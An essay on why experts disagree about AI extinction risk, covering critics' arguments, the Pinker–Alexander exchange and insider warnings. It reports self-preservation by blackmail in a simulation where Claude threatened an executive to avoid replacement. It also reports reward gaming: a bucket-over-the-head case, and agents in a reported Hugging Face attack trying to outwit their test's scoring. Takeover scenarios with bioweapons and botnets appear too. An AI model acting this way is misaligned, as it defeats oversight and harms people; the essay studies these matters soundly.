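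A theorist would reply that a chess program does nothing about the plug because its model of the world includes only a chessboard, and that companies are trying to build systems whose models include plugs. She would add that writing "never resist shutdown" into a system's instructions is different from training it to have that goal. The essay may still be right, and it identifies a real weak point in the argument that explaining the coffee robot again would not address.

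Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more precise. Thorstad, a philosopher, divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would seek them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

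The case for existential catastrophe needs the last claim, and Thorstad argues that its defenders mostly establish the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the coffee example, he means that an agent with several concerns has a large *c* even if nobody lists every forbidden act.

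Thorstad grants that training sometimes produces the wrong goal. One system, meant to minimize the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he doesn't think such cases come close to showing that an advanced system would be indifferent to human disempowerment. Russell imagined a machine that induces tumours in everyone alive to test cancer cures faster. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

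This test is weaker than the rest of his paper. It shows what a model says when asked, but theorists worry about what a model does when something obstructs its task. In a simulation described in the Human Progress essay, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled a plan to replace the model. The essay dismisses this as role-play prompted by an absurdly contrived script. That may be right, but GPT-4o's good answer could also be role-play.

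Some critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are also hard to accuse of ignorance. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, is by a reviewer who agrees with about half of the book and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

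### Distrust of long arguments

Many AI researchers seem to have heard the argument and given it some weight, but carried on as before. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, though only about 17% of those invited responded. Yet researchers' public conversation gave little sign that half of them thought the risk was that high.

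Some of the concerned explain this by differences in mindset. They think researchers confuse a cautious prediction with a cautious decision. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Predicting that AI will have modest effects sounds cautious in the forecaster's sense, but it is reckless as a basis for engineering. On this account, researchers are also waiting for an unmistakable alarm that may never come, and they assume that future systems will resemble the ones they know. The concerned also think researchers see extinction as remote and abstract, though they would never see the deaths of their friends and family that way.

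This account assumes that researchers share the theorist's picture of the world and behave badly within it. They may instead doubt that a long abstract argument without direct data is much evidence. Someone with this doubt can answer "10%" on a survey without having any settled belief that the number reflects. Such a sceptic understands the argument but rejects its method. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "vague theoretical arguments" and lengthy parables where a reader would expect evidence.

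Distrust of this kind is often sensible. Each step in an argument can seem plausible even when the conclusion is badly wrong, and practitioners have seen many elegant ideas fail when tested. But the same distrust applies equally to LeCun's reassuring forecasts, so a researcher who applies it consistently should have no firm opinion, rather than an estimate as confident as Ng's one in 10 million.

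People who dismiss AI risk often leave it unclear what they are rejecting. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk, he usually can't tell whether they think its probability is negligible or think we should ignore the risk even if its probability isn't negligible. A sceptic of the second sort might be the theorist's peer in judging the probability and disagree only about what to do.

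### How much a critic has to know

The main objection to this charge is that you can reject a literature's premises without mastering it. Atheists, for example, don't usually study theology before rejecting belief in God. When critics said that Richard Dawkins had written *The God Delusion* without knowing enough theology, the biologist PZ Myers answered in 2006 with a parody called "The Courtier's Reply". A courtier scolds someone for calling the emperor naked without having read the learned works on the leather of the emperor's boots, but those works are irrelevant if the emperor is wearing nothing.

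A sceptic can say the same about AI. If no one is going to build superintelligent machines, it doesn't matter how subtle the theory of their motives is. A theorist who responds with a reading list is behaving like the courtier.

However, a critic must at least describe the premise correctly. Theologians assert that God exists, and most of them would agree with an atheist who denied only that an old man lives on a cloud. The objection that machines won't have an urge to dominate is similar, because theorists can accept it and keep their conclusion. Describing the premise correctly is a modest requirement, since the five steps of the core argument fit on a page and someone who has read them carefully knows enough to reject one.

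A sceptic who rejects one premise must also reject it strongly enough to support her final estimate. Suppose she has looked only at the first step and gives it a 5% chance this century. The probability that every step holds is then at most 5%, a figure that would alarm most people in any other context. To reach one in 100,000, she must either be much more confident that the first step is false or show that the later steps are also very unlikely, which requires knowing what they are.

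### Restating the opponent's case

One way to test whether critics have misunderstood an argument is to ask them to state it in terms their opponents accept as fair. The test is useful because a critic can pass it and still disagree. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended something similar as a rule for debate. In an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, concerned and sceptical forecasters summarized each other's case.

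Bengio came close to passing this test in the 2019 exchange, when he was less worried than he is now. He summarized both sides in a paragraph, suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem of machines' values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Zador wrote that he agreed with much of the summary. LeCun asked for two corrections, including that his defensive AI systems would be like police, not an army. LeCun then gave a much better account of the dispute than the article that started it. He listed what he thought he and Russell agreed on, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and said that perhaps they differed only about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective nobody could change.

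People concerned about AI risk can also fail the test of summarising an opponent's view in terms the opponent would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the split among experts with an imaginary world in which physicists grow nuclear bombs without understanding them. Most of the leading physicists warn of radiation, and the rest reply that it "sounds ridiculous" and that people are always predicting doom. LeCun could not accept this as a summary of his view, which is about guardrails, gradual improvement and rival systems.

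Each side also complains that the other hasn't said anything definite enough to restate. Barnett and his co-authors say that there is "no standard argument to respond to", and in a passage that *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes, they add that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises". Yudkowsky and Soares, in turn, find LeCun's plan for guardrails too vague to criticize. Where such complaints are true, a bad summary may be the fault of the person being summarized. Agreeing on one written version first helps, as Thorstad does by taking his six premises almost word for word from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends the argument.

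The sceptic's opponent is also a poor judge of whether the sceptic has understood, since a theorist who believes that anyone who understood would agree will never be satisfied with a sceptic's summary. One could instead borrow the design of Collins's gravitational-wave experiment by mixing summaries of the argument by sceptics and believers, removing the names, and asking other believers to pick out the sceptics' summaries. A sceptic whose summary they can't pick out has understood the argument, even if it doesn't worry him.

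## The charge that the relevant experts are in other disciplines

A critic could restate the argument perfectly and still object that neither the people who build AI nor the people who theorize about it are qualified to judge it. The disaster they describe would have to happen through viruses, missiles or power grids, which few of them have studied. Other critics say the missing expertise is in language, minds or politics. If so, engineers and risk theorists who accuse each other of ignorance may both lack the relevant knowledge.

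### How everyone would die

Gary Marcus argues that most of the worried people inside AI companies know very little about the areas they imagine extinction coming from, according to a paraphrase by Talking Points Memo, an American political news site. He doesn't dismiss them altogether. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he found Coxon's account of the thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic disconcerting and plausible.

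The disciplines missing here would include virology, epidemiology and nuclear strategy, which are relevant to the fifth step of the core argument, in which people fail to stop the machines. *AI 2027*, a forecast that five authors published in April 2025, gives an example. In a passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Virologists are the relevant experts on whether a pathogen could spread that widely unnoticed and then kill on cue, and none of the five authors was a virologist.

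Theorists reply that the details don't matter, since a person can expect to lose to AlphaGo without being able to predict its moves. But Go players have all the information about the game and don't need to run experiments. Designing a new pathogen would almost certainly require experiments, and virologists know roughly how long these take and how often they fail.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined some of these routes in 2025. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, they concluded that AI could not currently cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. They said this could change if militaries put AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system broke in. They thought AI might transform the design of synthetic pathogens, but in their scenario people carried out the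 attack. Knowledge of the field therefore made these routes seem less likely but did not rule them out.

An expert who rules out one route to extinction lowers the total risk less when there are more routes. Suppose a hostile and very capable AI system had five independent ways of killing everyone, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one would work is 41%. If a nuclear strategist proved that missiles could never work, that chance would fall only to 34%. But the routes may not be independent. If one fails for a general reason, such as the need for trial and error in the physical world, the others become less likely to work too.

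Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade is a security researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told reporters that the doomsday arguments are unsound, that they are "sci-fi" with an appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking", and that they help AI companies recruit. Only the first remark is about the arguments themselves, and he gives no reason for it.

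His field could supply reasons, because security researchers know how far an intruder usually gets before someone notices. Gulf News reports that Amodei warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of computers infected with malicious software. Some experts find this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. A security researcher is probably a better judge of that than a risk theorist, although neither has defended a network against an attacker more capable than any person.

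### Language, minds and power

Emily Bender's complaint that journalists defer to people in the industry is mainly about whose views get heard. In Prospect, she calls for "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power that technology companies are amassing. Her own discipline, linguistics, bears on the first step. She is best known for arguing that language models produce fluent text without understanding it, and that readers supply the meaning. Because the first step is about performance, her argument would weaken the case for worry if a lack of understanding limited what the systems can do, but it would matter little if they could plan and write software well enough without it.

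Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, has often worked with Bender. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter's hypothetical risks distracted from harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. On this view, the missing experts are people who study or suffer these harms. The claim that the risks are a distraction is about priorities, so even if it is right, none of the five steps becomes less likely. Someone could accept it and still give extinction a 10% chance. The reply also treated the AI apocalypse as a fantasy, which is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

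Gebru's claim about distraction can be tested. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already worried them more. This counts against Gebru's claim as it applies to the public. The experiments didn't cover legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money to divide.

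The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Prospect* that AI companies have been able to set the terms of the debate by exploiting both old stories about artificial beings, from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, and a political culture poorly equipped to question technologists. He thinks the debate lacks the history of these ideas and the sciences of the mind. For instance, he objects to Russell's remark that people, when speaking, are also just next-word predictors, which he thinks would surprise linguists and cognitive scientists.

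Much of this concerns whether machines are conscious or resemble us, and the core argument doesn't require either. Ball comes closer to addressing the argument's first step when he calls artificial general intelligence an arbitrary "grab-bag" of abilities that happen to be achievable and commercially useful. He says AI's real successes have come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If that remained true, a machine better than people at most important work would be a long way off. The industry probably didn't frame the question, since Ball himself notes that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, were giving these warnings years ago.

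### Epistemic trespassing

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the name "epistemic trespassing" for experts in one field passing judgement in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, its skills or both, and they have trouble noticing because doing so often requires the knowledge they lack.

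Ballantyne doesn't think people should always stay in their own fields. He calls many important questions "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence and methods from several fields. The extinction question is a clear example, since several fields are relevant to its steps.

| Step | Fields with relevant evidence | Someone judging it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems | Machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics | Ball, a science writer |
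| Systems that pursue goals | Machine learning, economics | Alexander, a psychiatrist |
| Unintended goals | Machine learning | Pinker, a psychologist |
| Seeking power | Decision theory, perhaps evolutionary biology | LeCun, a computer scientist |
| People fail to stop them | Virology, security, nuclear strategy, political science | Hinton, a computer scientist |

The critics in this section also make claims outside their own disciplines. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, so when he doubts that AI could kill everyone, he is open to his own objection about virology. Guerrero-Saade is doing amateur psychology when he diagnoses a childish style of thinking, and Gebru's claim about distraction belongs to the study of political communication. Since people on both sides do this, the charge can justify discounting a particular person on a particular step of the argument, but not discounting one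 side as a whole.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: that the other field holds no relevant evidence, that the trespasser's own field already settles the question, and that the trespasser's skills transfer. Each can be true, but the first two are risky for someone who hasn't studied the other field.

The first defence causes the most trouble here, because the parties disagree about which fields are relevant. In a 2023 email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, Pinker complained that discussions of AI's existential threat had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology, the history of technology and "real AI" (Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*). A theorist can answer that evolutionary biology is irrelevant, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an evolved urge to dominate. Anyone can check whether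 she has studied biology, but whether a lack of it matters depends on whether machines' motives resemble evolved ones, which is part of the dispute. Discounting someone's opinion because she lacks training in a field can therefore seem independent of the dispute while presupposing an answer to it.

### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

Pinker set out his objections again in the autumn of 2026, after a challenge from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and has put the chance of extinction from AI at one in five to one in three. On 20 September, Alexander told Pinker that he had done enough calling people like Alexander paranoid, and offered to debate him anywhere.

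In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a public debate, writing that such debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and reduces a complex issue to two sides. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologized for any offence, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

Pinker first argues that such scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others. In his view, it is also limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment.

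Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that if later models keep improving, they will at some point pass people, even at the tasks the models do worst. He cited a 2017 parody "proving" that no machine could be larger than a human because things can be tall, wide or heavy and size is not one quantity, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

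Alexander also used evidence from Pinker's own discipline, psychology. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern across animal species. Alexander said that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Alexander is a psychiatrist, and neither he nor Pinker was trained in machine learning, the subject of their argument.

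The reply works against the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless when applied to machines, but it does less to show how far the trend will continue. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that comparing successive models to a preschooler and a high-school student assumes equal steps along one line. It adds that few engineers have studied the philosophy of mind that would test this assumption. Someone can rank models reliably without knowing how large the gaps between them are. That uncertainty matters more for forecasting when machines will overtake people than for judging whether they could.

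A common factor in test scores also doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. Models that are good at software tend to be good at trivia too, but that doesn't show how quickly a very capable model could learn things about cells or people that nobody has yet observed. Pinker and the virologist both make this point, and it may be Pinker's strongest.

Pinker also argues in his letter that the paper-clip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to a summary of an article in The Decoder by IT Home, a Chinese technology site. The exchange over Russell's coffee robot showed that instrumental convergence already answers this argument. Hollis Robbins describes a better one in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical scorecard of the dispute. Pinker holds that machines depend on chips and electricity that people provide, which gives us some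 protection. Alexander expects people to hand over control of these supplies. In *AI 2027*, the machine covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks, so the scenario at least allows for this dependence. Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether people would let a machine get that far.

In his second letter, published on 23 November and far longer than the first, Pinker attacks the numbers. According to Robbins, he calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". The complaint about false precision is fair, but calling a scenario preposterous is also an estimate, even without a number. Pinker also remarks that 2027, which the forecast's authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because they meant the year in which AI would reach a general human level, and the passage he quotes puts the extinction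 in mid-2030.

Other remarks in the exchange are about standing. In 2023 Pinker had described long chains of dubious assumptions as an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower". The complaint about dubious assumptions addresses the argument, since anyone can check the argument for them, but the remark about brainpower only explains why such people might make them. Alexander accused Pinker of promoting the ideas that people fear AI because they are male and that nobody should trust them because of their unconventional lifestyles. If he did, he was attacking their standing too.

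Alexander wrote that he had proposed the debate for satisfaction and not to seek truth, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Even if that were fair, it would have no bearing on whether intelligence is a single quantity.

Alexander's use of Pinker's past predictions is harder to classify. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed at simple puzzles about counting trophies, Alexander expected larger models to solve them and, by his account, Pinker did not. GPT-4 solved them. This counts against Pinker as a forecaster, and also against his theory of intelligence if his prediction followed from it. But Alexander overreaches when he treats Pinker's 2023 remark "I doubt it will improve exponentially" as a prediction that AI would stop improving. According to IT Home, Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release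 them.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and legal liability. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development.

### Being ignored and being right

Pinker's criticism has received considerable attention. Podcasters and debating societies sent Alexander many offers to host the two of them, and Shermer hosted Pinker on his podcast four days after the second letter (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, 2026). Hanania wrote in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* that talking to Pinker and another sceptic had shifted his views "quite a bit". Guerrero-Saade advises OpenAI.

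Bender's complaint is more plausible for less famous critics. It also concerns how journalists treat critics when they do quote them. Ball's example is the BBC presenter who could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton endorsed Hubinger's 10%. One interview can't establish a pattern; that would require counting whom journalists quoted that autumn, and on which questions.

If the count supported Bender, it would show that newspapers are a poor guide to how many informed people are worried. It wouldn't show that the critics were right, since experts also ignore many people whose theories are mistaken. A reader who became alarmed because every expert on the news seemed alarmed should then become less confident, but a reader persuaded by the five steps would have no reason to change her mind.

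## Insiders who say they have seen more than outsiders

After three Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argued that it seemed "reckless not to take them seriously", since the researchers see models the public hasn't. The same article called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Both remarks are fair. Someone who has seen more than you is better placed than a peer, so you should move towards her view, but you can't tell how far without knowing what she has seen.

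Discounting outsiders because they lack access easily satisfies Independence, since you can find out who has worked at OpenAI without deciding whether AI is dangerous. It is harder to find out whether working there gave anyone evidence about the risk of extinction.

### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He moved to Anthropic in 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned on 8 September after four months there. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

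Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right. He gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making its goals match human ones. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) also quotes Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

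Others soon made similar statements. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine people, including Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic and called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who proved theorems about power-seeking and had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

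Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. Hubinger made the same point about current models. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* includes both remarks. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

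### Colleagues who laughed

The BBC then spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted the warnings. Some had responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". According to Mesazhi, an Albanian news site that relayed the BBC's report, a former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue objectives that lead to people's deaths.

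Fraser objects to a stronger claim than Hubinger's, since a 10% chance is far from inevitable. The former OpenAI employee's complaint is more damaging because anyone can check that Coxon raised the possibility of AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how they would do it.

Rishub Jain, whom the BBC also quoted, is hard to count as a sceptic, since he worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety company in 2026. He attributed the mockery partly to the idea's age, saying that employees of AI companies had not suddenly started thinking the week before that AI would kill everyone. On his account, people could mock the warning because it was old, without thinking it was false.

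The BBC's report is a problem for anyone who says that outsiders would worry if they could see what insiders see, because it includes insiders who don't worry. They may have seen less than the insiders who do, since a data scientist at Meta wouldn't necessarily have used Anthropic's unreleased models, and some of the others had left their companies. If so, "insider" is too broad a label, and those who are worried would have to say which insiders saw the evidence that matters.

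### Unpublished results

An insider may know about experiments and models that the company has not made public. In late 2023, Coxon tried Q*, OpenAI's first model able to break a large problem into parts and reason through them, and marvelled as it worked through a tricky crossword (*Hindustan Times*, "The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic"). OpenAI did not release a reasoning model to the public until September 2024, so for most of a year Coxon had better evidence than outsiders about what AI could do. After that, outsiders could test a reasoning model themselves.

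Private evidence of this kind gives people a head start, which is valuable if events move quickly, but it doesn't explain a disagreement that has lasted for a decade. LeCun and Hinton have both had years to examine every model that was secret in 2023, and they are no closer to agreeing.

Coxon doesn't claim to have revealed any secrets. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and told his interviewer that he was only saying in public what researchers discuss privately. One of his more striking observations is that models know when people are testing them, but Anthropic had already described such behaviour in its own safety reports. He fears systems that would improve themselves faster than people could supervise them, and those don't exist inside the companies either.

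Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bolder claim to special knowledge in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 after he left OpenAI. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen. Yet he said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. In his central argument, he extended published trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that a machine able to do an AI researcher's job was plausible by 2027.

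An outsider could therefore check nearly all of it. The few hundred supposedly differed from everyone else in being willing to believe that the trends would continue. If "situational awareness" means that willingness, then discounting people for lacking it is circular, because lacking it just means rejecting the forecast.

The "Right to Warn" letter, which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued in the same month, is better evidence that companies know things outsiders don't. The signatories, six of them anonymous, wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their safeguards are and how likely various harms are. They said the companies have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They asked employers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism,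 and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and an independent body.

The philosopher Richard Feldman's slogan for such cases is "evidence of evidence is evidence." If you learn that a reliable person has good evidence for a claim, you gain some reason to believe it, even if she can't show you the evidence. The slogan applies only partly to the letter, because readers can learn from it that unpublished information about risk exists, but not whether that information is alarming. A company's unpublished test results, for example, could be reassuring.

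The philosopher Branden Fitelson pointed out that Feldman's slogan also has exceptions. Suppose you learn that a face-down card is black. This makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, which would guarantee that it is an ace. But it doesn't make the card any more likely to be an ace, because one in thirteen black cards is an ace, the same as in the whole pack. Similarly, learning that an insider is frightened makes it more likely that she has seen something terrible, but also that she has read the same books as her colleagues, so her fear may not be evidence of danger.

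### What colleagues think

Coxon's best evidence is about his colleagues' opinions. He told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotations from colleagues at Anthropic. Outsiders have no good way to learn how people talk at the company, and nobody there seems to have disputed the quotations.

He is a weaker witness on OpenAI, although he worked there for far longer. In remarks published by The Bhutanese, he said that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its staff leaked more, and that this made it harder to know what executives really thought. He also said that many more people there were working only for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. So when he writes that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, he is generalizing from one company to another that, by his own account, is different.

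The word "could" weakens the claim further, because both Hubinger and someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can agree that AI could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another of the nine in Zeteo's collection, wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, though he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

Much of what Coxon reported was already public. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%, a figure that appears in NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) therefore treats the resignation as "not-at-all breaking news". Coxon adds testimony that the executives mean what they say,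 which matters mainly to readers who had dismissed their statements as marketing.

Marks's remark about seniority could be stronger evidence. If senior staff see more unpublished results and are also more worried, the results may be causing the worry. But senior staff may be more worried because they joined when the field attracted mainly worried people, or they may only seem more worried because they are more willing to tell Marks what they think. He gave no figures, so readers cannot tell how strong the pattern is or whether it holds outside Anthropic.

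A reader who believes all this testimony should still avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose ten colleagues are worried because they have all seen the same chart of improving test scores. If the chart is public and the reader has already taken it into account, she learns from their opinions how ten informed people interpret it, but she doesn't gain ten new facts about AI.

### Insight that can't be passed on

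An insider might say that her evidence is a feel for these systems that comes from working with them every day, rather than a result or an opinion she has overheard. She may be unable to put it into words, like a doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill before any test confirms it.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen discussed a similar possibility in a 1996 essay. He believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he considered brilliant, believed they are compatible. Each knew all the other's arguments. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that he couldn't communicate and Lewis lacked. He was uncomfortable with this answer.

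Feldman replied that Lewis presumably also had a strong sense of seeing something that van Inwagen missed. Once each knows this about the other, that knowledge is itself evidence, and neither can use his own private insight as a reason to hold firm unless he has some further reason to think that his is the genuine one.

Hubinger may have a feel for where the models are heading, but so may the former OpenAI employee who found Coxon's fear exaggerated, and LeCun has had forty years to develop his. Someone without such experience can't decide whom to believe by asking who is most confident.

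The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, concluded in a joint 2009 paper that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. A researcher who trains AI models gets such feedback on whether the next one will be good at mathematics, but not on whether a superhuman system would kill everyone. She may therefore have excellent intuitions about next year's models and still be no better than a well-read outsider at judging the risk of extinction.

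Even the first sort can be badly wrong. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). The story is second-hand and concerns one person.

### Who speaks out

The public hears only from insiders who choose to speak, so a single warning is much less informative than it seems. Suppose that AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, that none of them has seen anything special, and that each still has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a public warning in a given year. The chance that all 5,000 stay silent that year is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so at least one warning is about 99.3% likely even though there is nothing new to warn about.

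Now suppose that the researchers have seen something alarming, which makes each of them three times as likely to speak. At least one warning is then practically certain, but it is only about 1.007 times as probable as it would be if they had seen nothing alarming. With a likelihood ratio this close to 1, a reader who learns that at least one insider has spoken out should barely change her mind.

The number of warnings is far more informative, because it can be compared with the number one would expect anyway. One would expect five warnings if the researchers had seen nothing alarming, and fifteen if they had. Fifteen warnings would be about 650 times as probable if they had seen something alarming, while exactly five would be about 90 times as probable if they hadn't.

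Nobody knows that expected rate, and the calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they didn't in September. The nine posts in Zeteo's collection appeared within 72 hours, and most of the ones it reproduces were replies to Coxon or Hubinger. Saying that your employer's product might kill everyone is easier after someone else has said it. The posts are still good evidence of what their writers believe, but they are not nine independent warnings.

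Insiders' silence is also hard to interpret. Employees who think the risk is negligible have no reason to resign over it, so outsiders rarely hear from them unless someone like the BBC asks. The Right to Warn signatories, however, described agreements and fears of retaliation that keep worried employees quiet. These effects work in opposite directions, and there is no obvious way to tell which is larger.

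Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had released 12 of them when the Czech site SMARTmania described them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

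A letter with many signatures is somewhat better evidence. In July 2026 hundreds of AI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for a slowdown. Even if the companies had 20,000 staff between them, 200 signatures would be a rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the example. But signing a letter alongside hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than resigning, so we would expect a higher rate anyway. A signer could also want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses and still think extinction very unlikely.

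Surveys avoid some of this because the researchers choose whom to ask. SMARTmania reports on a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, whose results came out in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and the mean was 18%. Roughly a tenth of the people invited responded, 1,489 in all. Most respondents presumably did not work for the leading companies, yet the survey's median is close to the figures that Hubinger and Nanda gave as minimums.

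The comparison is rough. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, which makes him more pessimistic than the median respondent, and Irving and Williams are far above both. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that insiders have seen something that would transform an ordinary researcher's opinion, since many researchers without insider access were already giving 10%.

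### Making private evidence public

Private evidence stops being a reason to defer to insiders once outsiders can examine it. The best example so far is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, to examine what its agents had done. In August they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test they were taking was scored so that they could outwit it.

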